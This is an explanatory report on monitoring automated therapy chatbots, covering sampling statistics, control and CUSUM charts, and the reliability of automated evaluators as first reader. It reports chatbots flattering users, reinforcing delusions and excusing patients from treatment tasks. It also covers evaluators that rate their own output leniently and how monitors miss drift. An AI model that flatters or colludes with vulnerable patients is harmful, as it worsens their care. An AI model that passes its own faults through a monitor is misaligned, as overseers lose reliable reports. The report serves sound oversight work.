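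Blind double reading means that two clinicians read the same conversation without seeing each other's verdict. Many breast-screening programmes use two readers, who find more cancers than one would. The simulation with patient messages suggests how much a second reader might help. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, two doctors chosen at random will both miss it 41 per cent of the time (13/20 × 12/19), compared with 65 per cent for one doctor. A second reader doubles the cost of review, but comparing the two verdicts also shows the director where her staff disagree.

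Reviewers could also record a judgement before they see the software's score. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. Explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect on physicians. This is good evidence for hiding the score at the start, though it comes from medical decisions rather than reviews of conversations. A reading list sorted by score would reveal roughly how each conversation scored, so the clinic would need to shuffle it.

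*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors trained to use AI. Three of the six sets of advice from ChatGPT-5.1 contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests, plus a traffic-light rating and a numerical rating for each case, which drew on three other language models. Their reasoning scored 7.6 points higher than that of doctors who saw the advice alone, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the accuracy figures and the case ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped.

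A sensible order would therefore be to read the conversation, record a verdict, see the score, and reread the conversation if the verdict and score differ. Each step has some support from other fields, but the combination is untested for therapy logs.

### What would settle the dispute

Even the worst miss rates don't show that full review makes patients less safe. The doctors in the message simulation missed two thirds of the errors, but reviewers who read every conversation and did equally badly would still catch a third of the poor ones. At Grow Therapy's fourfold ratio, reviewers who read only the tenth of conversations that the evaluator flagged would catch about 31 per cent of the poor ones, even if they missed none of those they read.

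The critics have a stronger case about cost, since selective reviewers would have read a tenth as much with nearly the same result. Full review could also do indirect harm if engineers and therapists stopped looking for problems because they believed someone else had read everything.

The vigilance argument applies mainly to a central team that reads hundreds of conversations a week. A therapist who reads a few of her own patients' logs spends less time on the task and has a reason to be interested.

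A direct test would compare three arrangements on the same conversations: a central team that reads everything, a central team that reads flagged conversations and a random sample, and therapists who read only their own patients' logs. Researchers would plant agreed faults at a realistic rate and record how many each group found, how quickly it found them, how many hours it spent, and how many false alarms it raised. For the therapists' logs, the researchers would have to write faults that fit patients' actual plans, and reveal them before anyone changed a patient's care.

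With one fault in every 200 conversations, it would take 20,000 conversations to include 100 faults. Reading them all at five minutes each would take the full-reading team about 1,700 hours, or one clinician's working year. If the selective readers found as many faults as the full readers, the critics would be right. If they found far fewer, a supplier defending selective reading would have to argue that the clinicians' time saved was worth the faults missed.

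## How many conversations must be read to notice a change?

A reviewer who recognises every bad reply will still miss those in the logs she doesn't open. The calculations in this section use an invented service whose patients have 5,000 conversations a week with an automated therapist. The clinical director's team reads a random sample of the logs, with every conversation equally likely to be chosen.

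### The chance of seeing a failure at all

Suppose a share p of conversations contains a certain fault. Each random log is free of it with probability 1 − p, so n logs are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That gives

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the software misses a hint of suicide in one conversation in 1,000, a team that reads 50 logs a week has about a 5 per cent chance each week of reading one of those conversations. For a 95 per cent chance, it must read about 3,000 logs, which takes 60 weeks. In that time, a service that holds about 5,000 conversations a week would miss a hint in about 300 of them.

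| Conversations with the fault | Chance that 50 random logs include one | Logs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 92% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.0% | about 15,000 |

These figures assume that readers never miss a fault. If they miss half, the last column roughly doubles.

The same formula can be used to estimate how high the fault rate could be when a sample contains no faults. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 50 logs contain no fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. After 300 clean logs it could still be about 1 per cent, which at this service would mean 50 faulty conversations every week.

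Logs from the same patient carry less information than the same number of logs from different patients, because a person tends to bring the same problems each time. If 100 logs come from 20 patients, five each, and the correlation between one patient's logs is 0.2, they give about as much information as 56 logs from separate patients (100 divided by 1 + 4 × 0.2). Reading only one conversation per patient avoids this loss.

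Random reading is therefore a poor way to find rare, dangerous failures. Finding those requires software that screens every conversation, even if the software is imperfect. Random reading works much better for common, subtle faults like the reply about the bus.

### A control chart for 100 logs a week

An update may make a familiar fault more common rather than introduce a new one. The director then has to decide whether this week's count is unusual. A control chart plots the weekly fault rate against a limit it would rarely cross by chance. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing medical AI, describes such charts as broadly applicable to healthcare data.

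Suppose the team reads 100 logs a week and usually finds a fault in 2 per cent of them. The ordinary week-to-week spread, the standard deviation σ, is

σ = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 100) = 0.014

By convention, the limit is three standard deviations above the usual rate, here 0.02 + 3 × 0.014, or about 6.2 per cent. Seven or more faults in a week therefore raise an alarm. If nothing has changed, this happens about once in 246 weeks, so the director would get a false alarm roughly every five years.

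A threshold that gives so few false alarms is slow to detect a real change. If an update doubles the fault rate to 4 per cent, the chance of seven or more faults in any one week is only about 10.6 per cent. The average wait for an alarm is therefore 1/0.106, or about nine weeks, and one time in ten it would be more than 20 weeks. During an average wait, the service would hold about 940 more poor conversations than usual. Larger changes are detected much sooner, with an average wait of two and a half weeks for a rise to 6 per cent and about one week for a rise to 10 per cent.

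Reading more logs shortens the wait. If the team reads 400 a week, the limit falls to about 4.1 per cent and the chart detects the same doubling in a little over two weeks. At five minutes a log, this takes clinicians 33 hours a week instead of eight. Even 400 logs a week would not be enough for rare faults. If the usual rate is one in 1,000 and the team reads 100 logs a week, a doubling takes more than a year to detect.

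If a director tightened the limit and investigated every week that looked worse than usual at the 5 per cent significance level, a stable service would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over a year of separate weekly tests. Companies that monitor language models have a similar habit of repeating a significance test on recent scores whenever a new score arrives. When Li (2026) examined this practice in *Who Drifted*, the test raised a false alarm on 75 per cent of the streams of scores in which nothing had changed.

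The chart also depends on knowing the usual rate. Ten faults in 500 logs give an estimate of 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 3.6 per cent. If it is 3 per cent, a limit of seven will raise a false alarm about every 32 weeks. A service that reviews every conversation in its first months, as staged autonomy requires, can estimate the rate much more precisely.

### A cumulative sum chart

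The control chart judges each week alone, so three slightly bad weeks in a row count for nothing. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's faults − 3)

The allowance of 3 lies between the two faults the team expects in a normal week and the four it would expect if the fault rate doubled. The total therefore tends to fall back to zero in normal weeks and to climb by one a week after a doubling. In this example, the director investigates when the total reaches 6.

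| Week | Faults in 100 logs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 6: alarm |

No week reached seven faults, so the control chart would not have signalled a change. The total was last zero in week 1, which suggests that the change began around week 2.

Averaged over all possible sequences of weekly counts, this CUSUM, starting from zero, detects a doubling in about 6.2 weeks, compared with 9.4 for the control chart. The earlier detection would spare the service's patients about 320 poor conversations. The CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms, about one every 460 weeks, and doesn't require anyone to read more logs.

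The control chart detects a large jump slightly sooner, because seven faults in one week trigger it, whereas a CUSUM that starts at zero needs nine. A service can plot both from the same counts.

### What Utah's stages can prove

The same arithmetic applies to agreement rates. The Utah Office of AI Policy lets Legion Health's renewal software leave its first stage if it has at most four disagreements in 250 requests. Four disagreements give an observed rate of 1.6 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as about 3.6 per cent. This is a one-sided 95 per cent bound, which means that if the true rate were any higher, four or fewer disagreements would occur less than one time in 20. With nine disagreements in the next 1,000 requests, the true rate could be as high as about 1.6 per cent.

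Software whose true disagreement rate is 3 per cent would wrongly pass the first stage about one time in eight, and software with a true rate of 1 per cent would wrongly fail it about one time in nine. The first stage is a reasonable screen while a physician still checks each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. It would be a weak basis for stopping review, so the second stage of 1,000 matters more.

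The third stage relies on a random monthly sample, but the published summary of the terms doesn't give the sample's size. If it were 50 requests, a month of perfect agreement would rule out only disagreement rates above about 6 per cent. Legion could prove in the second stage that its software was good, then have no quick way to notice if the software got worse. Combining the monthly samples in a CUSUM chart would help, as long as the software's version stayed the same.

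### Why flagged logs can't give the overall rate

If a team reads mostly flagged conversations, its fault rate describes the flagging software's choices as much as the automated therapist.

Suppose 5 per cent of conversations carry a flag. The team reads 200 flagged logs and finds 40 poor ones, or 20 per cent. It also reads a random 200 of the unflagged logs and finds 10, or 5 per cent, which matches the fourfold ratio in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*. Altogether 50 of the 400 logs were poor, but the service's fault rate is not 12.5 per cent, because the team read flagged logs far more heavily than the rest. The director has to weight each group by its share of all conversations:

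overall rate = (0.05 × 20%) + (0.95 × 5%) = 5.75%

The unweighted figure can also change when the software's behaviour has not. If the team reads 300 flagged and 100 unflagged logs the next month, and the software behaves as before, the team will find about 65 poor ones, and the apparent fault rate will rise from 12.5 to 16 per cent. A director who saw that rise might roll back a version that was performing no worse than before.

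Weighting requires a random sample of unflagged logs, because the rate among them is otherwise unknown. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends such random reviews, with targeted high-risk samples reported separately. If a clinic uses a second reader only when the clinician and the software disagree, the paper also recommends checking a random sample of cases where they agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

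Reviewers usually devote too little of their reading to the unflagged sample. In the example, the overall rate is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 200 unflagged logs.

An average for the whole service can also hide a fault that affects one group. Li simulated a mild fall in quality in only one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the fall, but one that pooled all topics never did, even when a more expensive evaluator scored 30 per cent of the items. A therapy service could keep separate charts for panic, depression and eating disorders, though each extra chart adds false alarms and needs enough logs to be useful.

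### Replaying a fixed test set

Staff can find a fault before release by replaying a fixed test set, the same scripted conversations each time, on every version, whereas a random sample reveals the fault only after patients have encountered it.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple first measure, the share of test cases whose type of outcome changes between versions. For an automated therapist, the types might be replying, declining to answer and escalating to a person. Suppose the old and new versions each escalate 30 of 200 scripted conversations, but the new version no longer escalates six that the old one did and escalates six others instead. The total is the same, but 12 outcomes, or 6 per cent, have changed, and a clinician should read those 12 conversations.

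*RADE* points out that a change in outcome isn't necessarily a fault, and that the measure misses changes in the content of an answer. In the bus conversation, a good version and a bad one would both have replied. A clinician therefore also needs to mark each reply in the test set, for example on whether it excused the patient from a task in her plan. *RADE* proposes adding a new set of cases at each update, so that the test keeps up with changes in what people ask.

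Some of the 12 changes may be noise, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which measures how much two runs of the same version differ. He cites earlier work in which repeated answers disagreed 2.8 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 7.0 per cent for GPT-4. If two runs of the same version differ in 7 per cent of answers, a 6 per cent difference between versions would not be evidence of a change.

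Kaplan also compares versions case by case. If the old version fails 20 of the 200 replayed conversations and the new one fails 30, the rates of 10 and 15 per cent, treated as two separate samples, could easily differ by chance (p = 0.13). But if both versions fail the same 16 conversations, the new version fails 14 that the old one passes and passes only four that the old one fails. A split at least as uneven as 14 to four would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, so the new version is probably worse, which the two totals alone would not establish.

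To test his method, Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked them questions about other things, such as whether they would accept being shut down. The method detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers and little from the AI that scored them, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better scorer. The drift was concentrated in certain kinds of behaviour, and a single overall score would have missed it. A clinic should therefore check avoidance, crisis handling and flattery separately.

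One of the two models could reason step by step before it answered. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90 per cent of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Both models were small and Kaplan caused the drift deliberately, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a commercial product. Still, shortening a model's reasoning to save money could expose a fault that the last replay missed, so a supplier that does this should repeat the test with the new setting.

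Staff should replay the set after every announced update and also on a schedule, because some updates are not announced. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes earlier research that found substantial changes in commercial models, often without explicit notice to users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania and similar subjects, with another model playing the user for 20 turns. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, the balance had roughly reversed under the same model name, which OpenAI can point at newer versions. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but the reversal was very large.

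A supplier that replays its test set on the bare model could also get results quite unlike what patients see. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app and through the API, the connection that developers use, and found that the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. The replay should therefore go through the finished product, with its prompt, filters and retrieved documents.

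Test sets also become less useful as engineers tune the prompt to them. If engineers adjust the prompt until every scripted conversation passes, a pass no longer predicts much about new conversations. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose basing release decisions on cases that developers have never used to guide their work. A clinic could keep its own small test set and tell the supplier which kinds of fault it found without sharing the scripts.

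### Signals that cover every conversation

Software can count some events in every conversation across the service, and changes are easier to detect quickly when the counts are larger. If 2 per cent of the 5,000 weekly conversations end in an escalation, the usual count is 100, with three-sigma limits at about 70 and 130. A fall to 50 would be clear within a week. It would need investigating as much as a rise, since a change to the escalation threshold could have caused it.

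*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends tracking the number of alerts, how often staff override the software, how quickly users respond, safety events and outcomes. For an automated therapist, the director could add the length of conversations and how often patients return. Both are easy to collect, but they could rise whether the software is helping patients or flattering them.

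Symptom scores measure more directly whether the service helps patients, but they arrive late. Suppose the director wants to detect a one-point difference on a depression questionnaire between patients who used the old version and those who used the new one. If changes in patients' scores have a standard deviation of about five points, she would need around 400 patients on each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and would have to wait weeks for the new scores. Symptom scores are therefore a poor way to catch problems soon after an update, but they may be the only sign of a slow decline that readers have got used to.

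One screenshot of dangerous advice is enough to open an investigation without any statistics, as it was with Tessa. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Drift detectors tried on clinical AI

The published tests of these methods come mostly from software that predicts or classifies, where each output is a number or a yes or no. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried a CUSUM on two commercial products that read chest X-rays, using past images from two NHS trusts. Their version adjusts for the patients. A model first estimates, from age and sex, how likely each image is to produce a positive finding. If that probability is q, and the chart is looking for a doubling of the odds,

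a positive finding adds ln(2 / (1 + q)), and a negative one subtracts ln(1 + q)

A therapy service could use the same sum for escalations. An escalation would add 0.67 if the patient's expected chance of escalation was 2 per cent, but only 0.43 if it was 30 per cent. The chart would then be less likely to raise an alarm just because the service had accepted sicker patients.

Luis and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each finding to set an alarm limit with a false-alarm risk of about 5 per cent. The products' outputs were stable for most findings, and the charts signalled few changes. Neither supplier updated its model during the study, so the results are better evidence that the monitor raises few false alarms than that it would detect a bad update. Some of the team work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

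At one trust in the study, readers accepted the software's findings more and more often over three months, which the researchers think may show growing automation bias. A rising agreement rate can therefore mean that reviewers have stopped checking, whereas under staged autonomy it counts as evidence that the software is reliable. The platform also kept its raw data for only 30 days, which could leave a clinic without the logs it needs to investigate an alarm. The researchers extracted the second trust's data after that period had passed, so they could report two of their three kinds of monitoring only for the first trust.

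*KAISEN* (2026) tested how well a CUSUM chart detects deliberate drift in clinical risk models, in this case growing unfairness towards patients on Medicaid or without insurance. At the middle of three alarm limits, the chart caught the drift in 40 of 48 runs. The runs fell into three groups of 16, each with a different random starting number. One group produced all 27 false alarms, and another accounted for seven of the eight misses. Because the same limit was too sensitive in one group and not sensitive enough in another, each clinic has good reason to set limits from its own data. *KAISEN* also warns that the average detection delay leaves out drifts the chart never caught, so a strict limit can make detection look faster than it is.

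Subasri and colleagues used a detector that doesn't need to wait for patient outcomes. It compares a model's predictions for recent patients with its predictions for earlier ones, and signals when the two patterns differ too much. It worked best with samples of 1,000 hospital stays. Retraining the model when the detector signalled gave better results than retraining at fixed intervals. A similar detector for therapy might compare the subjects and lengths of this fortnight's conversations with those of last season's. It could detect new patients or a new style of reply, but not whether the replies were good.

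None of these studies tested an automated therapist. They support using CUSUM charts and local limits, but the delays in the hypothetical service are only calculated, and a real service whose reviewers disagreed would probably take longer to notice a change.

### When an alarm goes off

Clinics should decide in advance how they will respond to an alarm, because a director who has just seen a bad number is under pressure to explain it away. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds. In the invented service, seven minor faults in a week could trigger a warning, while a single reply that encouraged suicide would stop the software at once.

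After a warning, the director first compares versions by sorting the faulty logs by foundation model, system prompt, retrieved documents and time. If six of the seven came from a version that had handled only a third of conversations, there is less than a 1 in 100 probability that so many would come from that version by chance. If the faulty logs are spread evenly across versions, she should check whether the patients or the reviewers have changed.

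Next, she has clinicians re-read logs blind. She mixes 50 logs from the alarm week with 50 that the team scored months ago, and removes the dates and earlier verdicts. If the clinicians now find more faults in the old logs than the team did at the time, their standard has become stricter and the software may be unchanged. An automated evaluator needs the same check if it produced the count. In Li's method, the evaluator regularly re-scores a fixed set of items that people have already scored. A change in the product can't affect those scores, so a shift in them points to the evaluator. In 60 runs with a new version of the evaluator, the method identified the evaluator as the cause every time.

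She may have to act before she is sure, because clinicians would need to read about 1,100 logs from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 2 per cent fault rate from a 4 per cent one. At 100 logs a week, that would take 11 weeks for each version. If the supplier can restore the old version in a day, it makes sense to do so on weaker evidence. If the evidence is weaker still, she can hold the update, so that patients already on the new version keep it and nobody else receives it.

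A rollback can also do harm, because the old version may lack a recent safety fix. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that disabling an evaluator that blocks unsafe replies or routes urgent cases may remove a safeguard, and they recommend checking the fallback before release. If no safe version is available, the service should pause the software and give patients a person to contact.

Restoring the software doesn't help people who have already received the bad advice. The CUSUM's last zero and the version records give a starting date, but this service has 25,000 conversations in five weeks. The team has to narrow them down, for instance to patients on the affected version whose treatment includes exposure, and start with those at highest risk. Their therapists can then ask what happened, and one would learn that her patient had stopped taking the bus.

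The director reports the fault to the supplier straight away, because other clinics may be running the same version, and records it in her service's incident log. Patients who received harmful advice should hear about it from someone they know. She or the supplier also informs the regulator where national rules require it. Clinicians then rewrite the faulty conversations as scripts, without identifying details, and add them to the fixed test set to replay on every later version.

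## Can an automated evaluator be trusted as first reader?

Reading logs at random finds rare failures too slowly, so most services will probably have an automated evaluator read them first. Its flags then determine which logs clinicians open. A false alarm takes up about five minutes of a clinician's time, but if the evaluator fails to flag a harmful conversation, clinicians may never read it.

### From rubric to flag

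Clinicians first write a rubric that lists the faults to look for and describes good and unacceptable replies. Software puts the rubric and the conversation into a prompt and sends it to the evaluator. The evaluator returns a score for each item, usually with a short reason. The software then flags conversations whose scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

The mock conversation in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* about a friend with bipolar disorder illustrates these steps. The client asked whether she just needed to protect herself, and the coach answered, "Protecting yourself is the right call here." The evaluator failed the conversation on the rubric item for sycophancy, explaining that the coach had gone beyond validation into "sycophantic collusion".

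Whether a clinician sees that verdict depends on the service's threshold for flagging conversations. A service that flagged only poor overall ratings would miss this one, since its overall rating was acceptable. Flagging every failed item would catch it but give clinicians more to read. Bentley and colleagues' rating scheme for suicide risk rates each dimension by the worst thing the chatbot does on it, so good replies can't offset a dangerous one.

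The reply about the bus would probably pass under any of these rules, because it was warm and contained no obvious danger. To catch it, the evaluator would need the treatment plan in its prompt and a rubric item about excusing patients from tasks. Research on general chatbots gives this idea some support. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reviews work by Kim and colleagues, who found that case-specific rubrics worked better than coarse ones.

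### False alarms and missed crises

An evaluator's sensitivity is the share of bad conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it passes. When crises are rare, even an evaluator with high specificity produces many false alarms.

If one in 100 of the invented service's 5,000 weekly conversations involves a suicidal crisis, an evaluator with 90 per cent sensitivity flags 45 of the 50 crises and misses five. If its specificity is 99 per cent, it also flags about 50 of the other 4,950 conversations, so more than half of its flags are false.

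| Crises in 5,000 conversations | Specificity | Crises flagged | Crises missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 45 | 5 | 50 | 53% |
| 50 | 95% | 45 | 5 | 248 | 85% |
| 10 | 99% | 9 | 1 | 50 | 85% |
| 10 | 95% | 9 | 1 | 250 | 97% |

In general, if p is the share of conversations that involve a crisis,

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

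An evaluator that looks good on a test set in which half the conversations are crises can therefore bury a clinic in false alarms.

An automated evaluator has been tested on real patients' conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the evaluator's results. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The evaluator had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2 per cent.

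The evaluator detected all six cases, but with so few, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54 per cent. At that rate, it would miss 23 of the week's 50 crises in the invented service. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI.

The Ash team also raised its threshold during the study. The evaluator scored every conversation four times. For a batch of 10,000 from September 2025, one flag in four runs was enough to send a conversation on for checking, and 576 qualified. For a December batch of the same size, the team required three flags, and 224 qualified. The stricter rule would have removed 318 of the 576 September conversations from checking, and none of those turned out to be a case in which Ash had failed to offer crisis resources.

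### Evaluators compared with clinicians

Bentley and colleagues gave four language models the form that their clinicians had used to rate 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk. The models' agreement with the clinicians' majority rating ranged from 0.77 to 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, about as high as the clinicians' agreement with one another.

A first reader mainly has to catch dangerous conversations, and the models were less reliable at this. When most clinicians rated the potential for harm as high, the models gave the same rating only 77 to 85 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall agreement with the clinicians but the lowest sensitivity to serious harm, while GPT-5.2 had the highest sensitivity and somewhat lower agreement. The differences were small, but a service that chose its evaluator by overall agreement would have picked the model that missed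 serious harm most often.

The mistakes also varied by subject. GPT-4o was more often stricter than the clinicians about whether the chatbot had guided the user to human care, but more often too lenient about whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts.

For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) turned published case descriptions of people with psychosis into 16 first-person messages, collected replies from four chatbots, and asked seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies. Two people answered the questions and settled their disagreements, then three automated evaluators answered the same questions. The best evaluator reached a kappa of 0.75 with the human answers, and the weakest reached 0.56.

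Agreement on individual questions varied widely around these averages. The best evaluator matched the human answers perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but a majority vote of the three evaluators reached a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a reply encouraged or embellished a delusion. In the study's worst example, a simulated user believed that hostile green shadows wanted to steal their powers, and the chatbot suggested a protective barrier, which could be "physical or metaphysical".

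Clinicians had advised the two human raters, but neither rater had clinical training. Every message came from a case of psychosis, so the study can't show how often the evaluators would raise false alarms about other patients.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger study, in which three experts with psychiatric training and four automated evaluators scored ten replies to each of 1,000 patient messages on seven five-point scales. The evaluators scored replies higher than the experts did, especially on empathy, where the gap was 0.6 to 0.8 of a point. They ranked the chatbots much as the experts did on guidance, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.95, but agreed less on safety, where correlations were 0.26 to 0.69.

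Even the high correlations are weak evidence that an automated evaluator can be trusted as first reader, because Badawi and colleagues averaged each chatbot's scores over all the conversations before comparing them. The correlations therefore measure how well an evaluator can tell a better chatbot from a worse one, but a clinic needs to know whether it can pick out one bad reply. The low correlations for safety should also be read with caution, because the experts gave nearly every chatbot a high safety score, which leaves little variation for a correlation to measure.

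### An audit with simulated patients

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a system built to find harm that develops during a conversation. One language model plays a patient, a second is the chatbot under test, and a third is the evaluator.

Each simulated patient combines one of five vulnerabilities with one of six aims. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment. The aims include getting a belief confirmed, winning permission for something risky, and seeking reassurance that makes avoidance easier. The team ran each of the 30 profiles three times against each of nine general chatbots, for 810 conversations. The simulated patient tried to draw out a failure, and the conversation ended when the patient judged that it had succeeded,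 or after ten exchanges. The evaluator then scored the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions, 13 of which concern mental health.

Concerning behaviour was widespread and usually increased as the conversation went on. It was worst with simulated patients who had psychosis or mania and mildest with those who had OCD. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones from the same company, but newer versions of xAI's Grok did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. When the researchers replaced one concerning reply with a safer version, the chatbot's later replies were less concerning for at least five exchanges.

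Simulated patients who wanted reassurance drew some of the lowest scores. That could be good news about replies like the one about the bus, or it could mean that the evaluator is poor at detecting this fault. The pooled clinician ratings aren't enough to tell which.

For those ratings, 27 doctors scored 375 single exchanges, and most exchanges were scored only once. The evaluator's scores correlated with an individual doctor's at 0.49, while the scores of two doctors who rated the same exchange correlated at 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the evaluator is at least as reliable as an independent clinician.

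The comparison makes the evaluator look slightly better than it is, because two doctors' scores both contain random error. If each doctor's score is a noisy version of a shared judgement, a perfect measure of that judgement would correlate with one doctor at about √0.41, or 0.64. The evaluator's 0.49 is about three quarters of that. The doctors also may not have been specialists, since seventeen did not give a specialty and none of the other ten reported being a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team scored a third of the whole conversations and agreed with the evaluator much more closely, at 0.73, but he had built the system.

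SIM-VAIL looks most useful for comparing versions of a chatbot before release, where it offers far more variety than a small set of scripts. A clinic can't use it to estimate how often its own patients get a bad reply, because the simulated patients were trying to provoke one and the models tested lacked the prompts and filters of a finished product.

### Shared blind spots

An evaluator may approve a bad reply because it would have written the same one. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested this by having four models score conversations that included their own. On average, a model scored its own behaviour 0.9 points less concerning than the other three models did on the ten-point scale. The researchers found no general leniency towards other models from the same company.

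They kept such pairings out of their scores for whole conversations. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each exchange for all nine chatbots, including itself, so the exchange scores it gave itself may be too favourable.

Bentley and colleagues advise against letting a model evaluate itself or other models in its family, and suggest pooling several evaluators. Pooling helps only if the evaluators make different mistakes. If three evaluators each catch 80 per cent of bad replies and their errors are independent, a majority vote catches about 90 per cent (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), but if all three miss the same replies, it catches only 80 per cent. In the psychosis study, the majority vote had a kappa of 0.74, against 0.75 for the best single evaluator.

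Agreement between evaluators is therefore poor evidence that they are right. In the SIM-VAIL study, scores from automated evaluators from Anthropic and OpenAI correlated at 0.91, far higher than either would be expected to reach with a doctor. That agreement probably comes partly from accuracy, but it may also come from both evaluators rating the same style of reply as kind.

Evaluators have other biases that a clinic should test for. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* describes earlier work by Zheng and colleagues in which GPT-4 agreed with people on 85 per cent of choices between chatbot answers, but tended to favour longer answers and its own. A therapy chatbot that became wordier after an update might score better for that reason alone.

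### When the evaluator changes

The evaluator usually runs on a commercial foundation model too, so the supplier can change or retire that model. The evaluator's scores then change even though the therapy has stayed the same.

Automated evaluators give similar ratings when they repeat an evaluation. When Bentley and colleagues ran each evaluator five times on the same conversations, agreement between its ratings was 0.92 to 0.98. Rewording the instructions also made little difference in the SIM-VAIL study. Changing the model matters more, since agreement between pairs of different evaluators in Bentley's study was only 0.73 to 0.87.

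Changing the evaluator can also shift the average score. In Badawi's study, GPT-4o's guidance scores averaged 0.77 points above the experts', and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's averaged 0.25 above. A service that switched from GPT-4o to Claude would have seen its guidance scores fall by about half a point on a five-point scale, and might have mistaken this for the chatbot getting worse.

Staff also change evaluators on purpose. Grow Therapy refines its scoring criteria as clinicians find new problems, so a score from the first month and one from the tenth may not measure the same thing. To compare them, the company would have to re-score old conversations with the current evaluator or check the evaluator against a fixed set, as Li does.

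An unchanged evaluator can get worse when the chatbot changes. GPT-4o's agreement with Bentley's clinicians was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with the newer Gemini 3. Part of that gap may arise because GPT-4o favours its own style, but the clinicians also agreed less with each other about chatbots that wrote longer, more complicated replies. A clinic should therefore recheck its evaluator whenever the therapy model changes.

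### Harm that builds over weeks

Williams and colleagues argue that some of the most important harms are never visible from one conversation alone. Over weeks or months, a chatbot may weaken a patient's sense of agency, take the place of her friends or strengthen a false belief. An evaluator that assesses each conversation separately could rate every one "Good" while this happens.

The Ash study has a small example of what a reviewer can miss by reading only one conversation. In one of the three cases in which Ash failed to provide crisis resources for self-harm, the user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later. A reviewer who saw all three conversations would know that the risk had recurred within ten days. Another user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. Ash's live safety classifier did not trigger when the user later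 wrote only in the code.

A service could track patients across sessions in several ways:

- It can chart each patient's scores, flags and frequency of use. This is cheap, and would show a patient who wrote twice a week in March and twice a day in May. It can't reveal a harm that the evaluator gives a normal score every time.
- It can carry short notes from one conversation to the next, as OpenAI does for safety concerns in ChatGPT. The notes could explain a patient's private code, but only if the software that wrote them recognised its importance.
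- It can give the evaluator several weeks of conversations at once and ask what has changed. This is the most direct way to look for growing dependence or a belief that is hardening. It is also the most expensive, and an evaluator that reads months of a patient's one-sided account might absorb her view of events, as Grow Therapy's coach did.

Automated evaluators need much more testing than they have had. The comparisons with clinicians described above each used a single reply, exchange or conversation. SIM-VAIL sorted its conversations into four patterns, in which concern stayed low, rose gradually, rose early, or rose and then fell. The same method might work on a patient's sessions over several months, but the study's conversations had at most ten exchanges with a simulated patient. It also scored each exchange without considering the earlier ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues left scoring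 with that context for future work, partly because of the cost. OpenAI has tested its safety notes itself.

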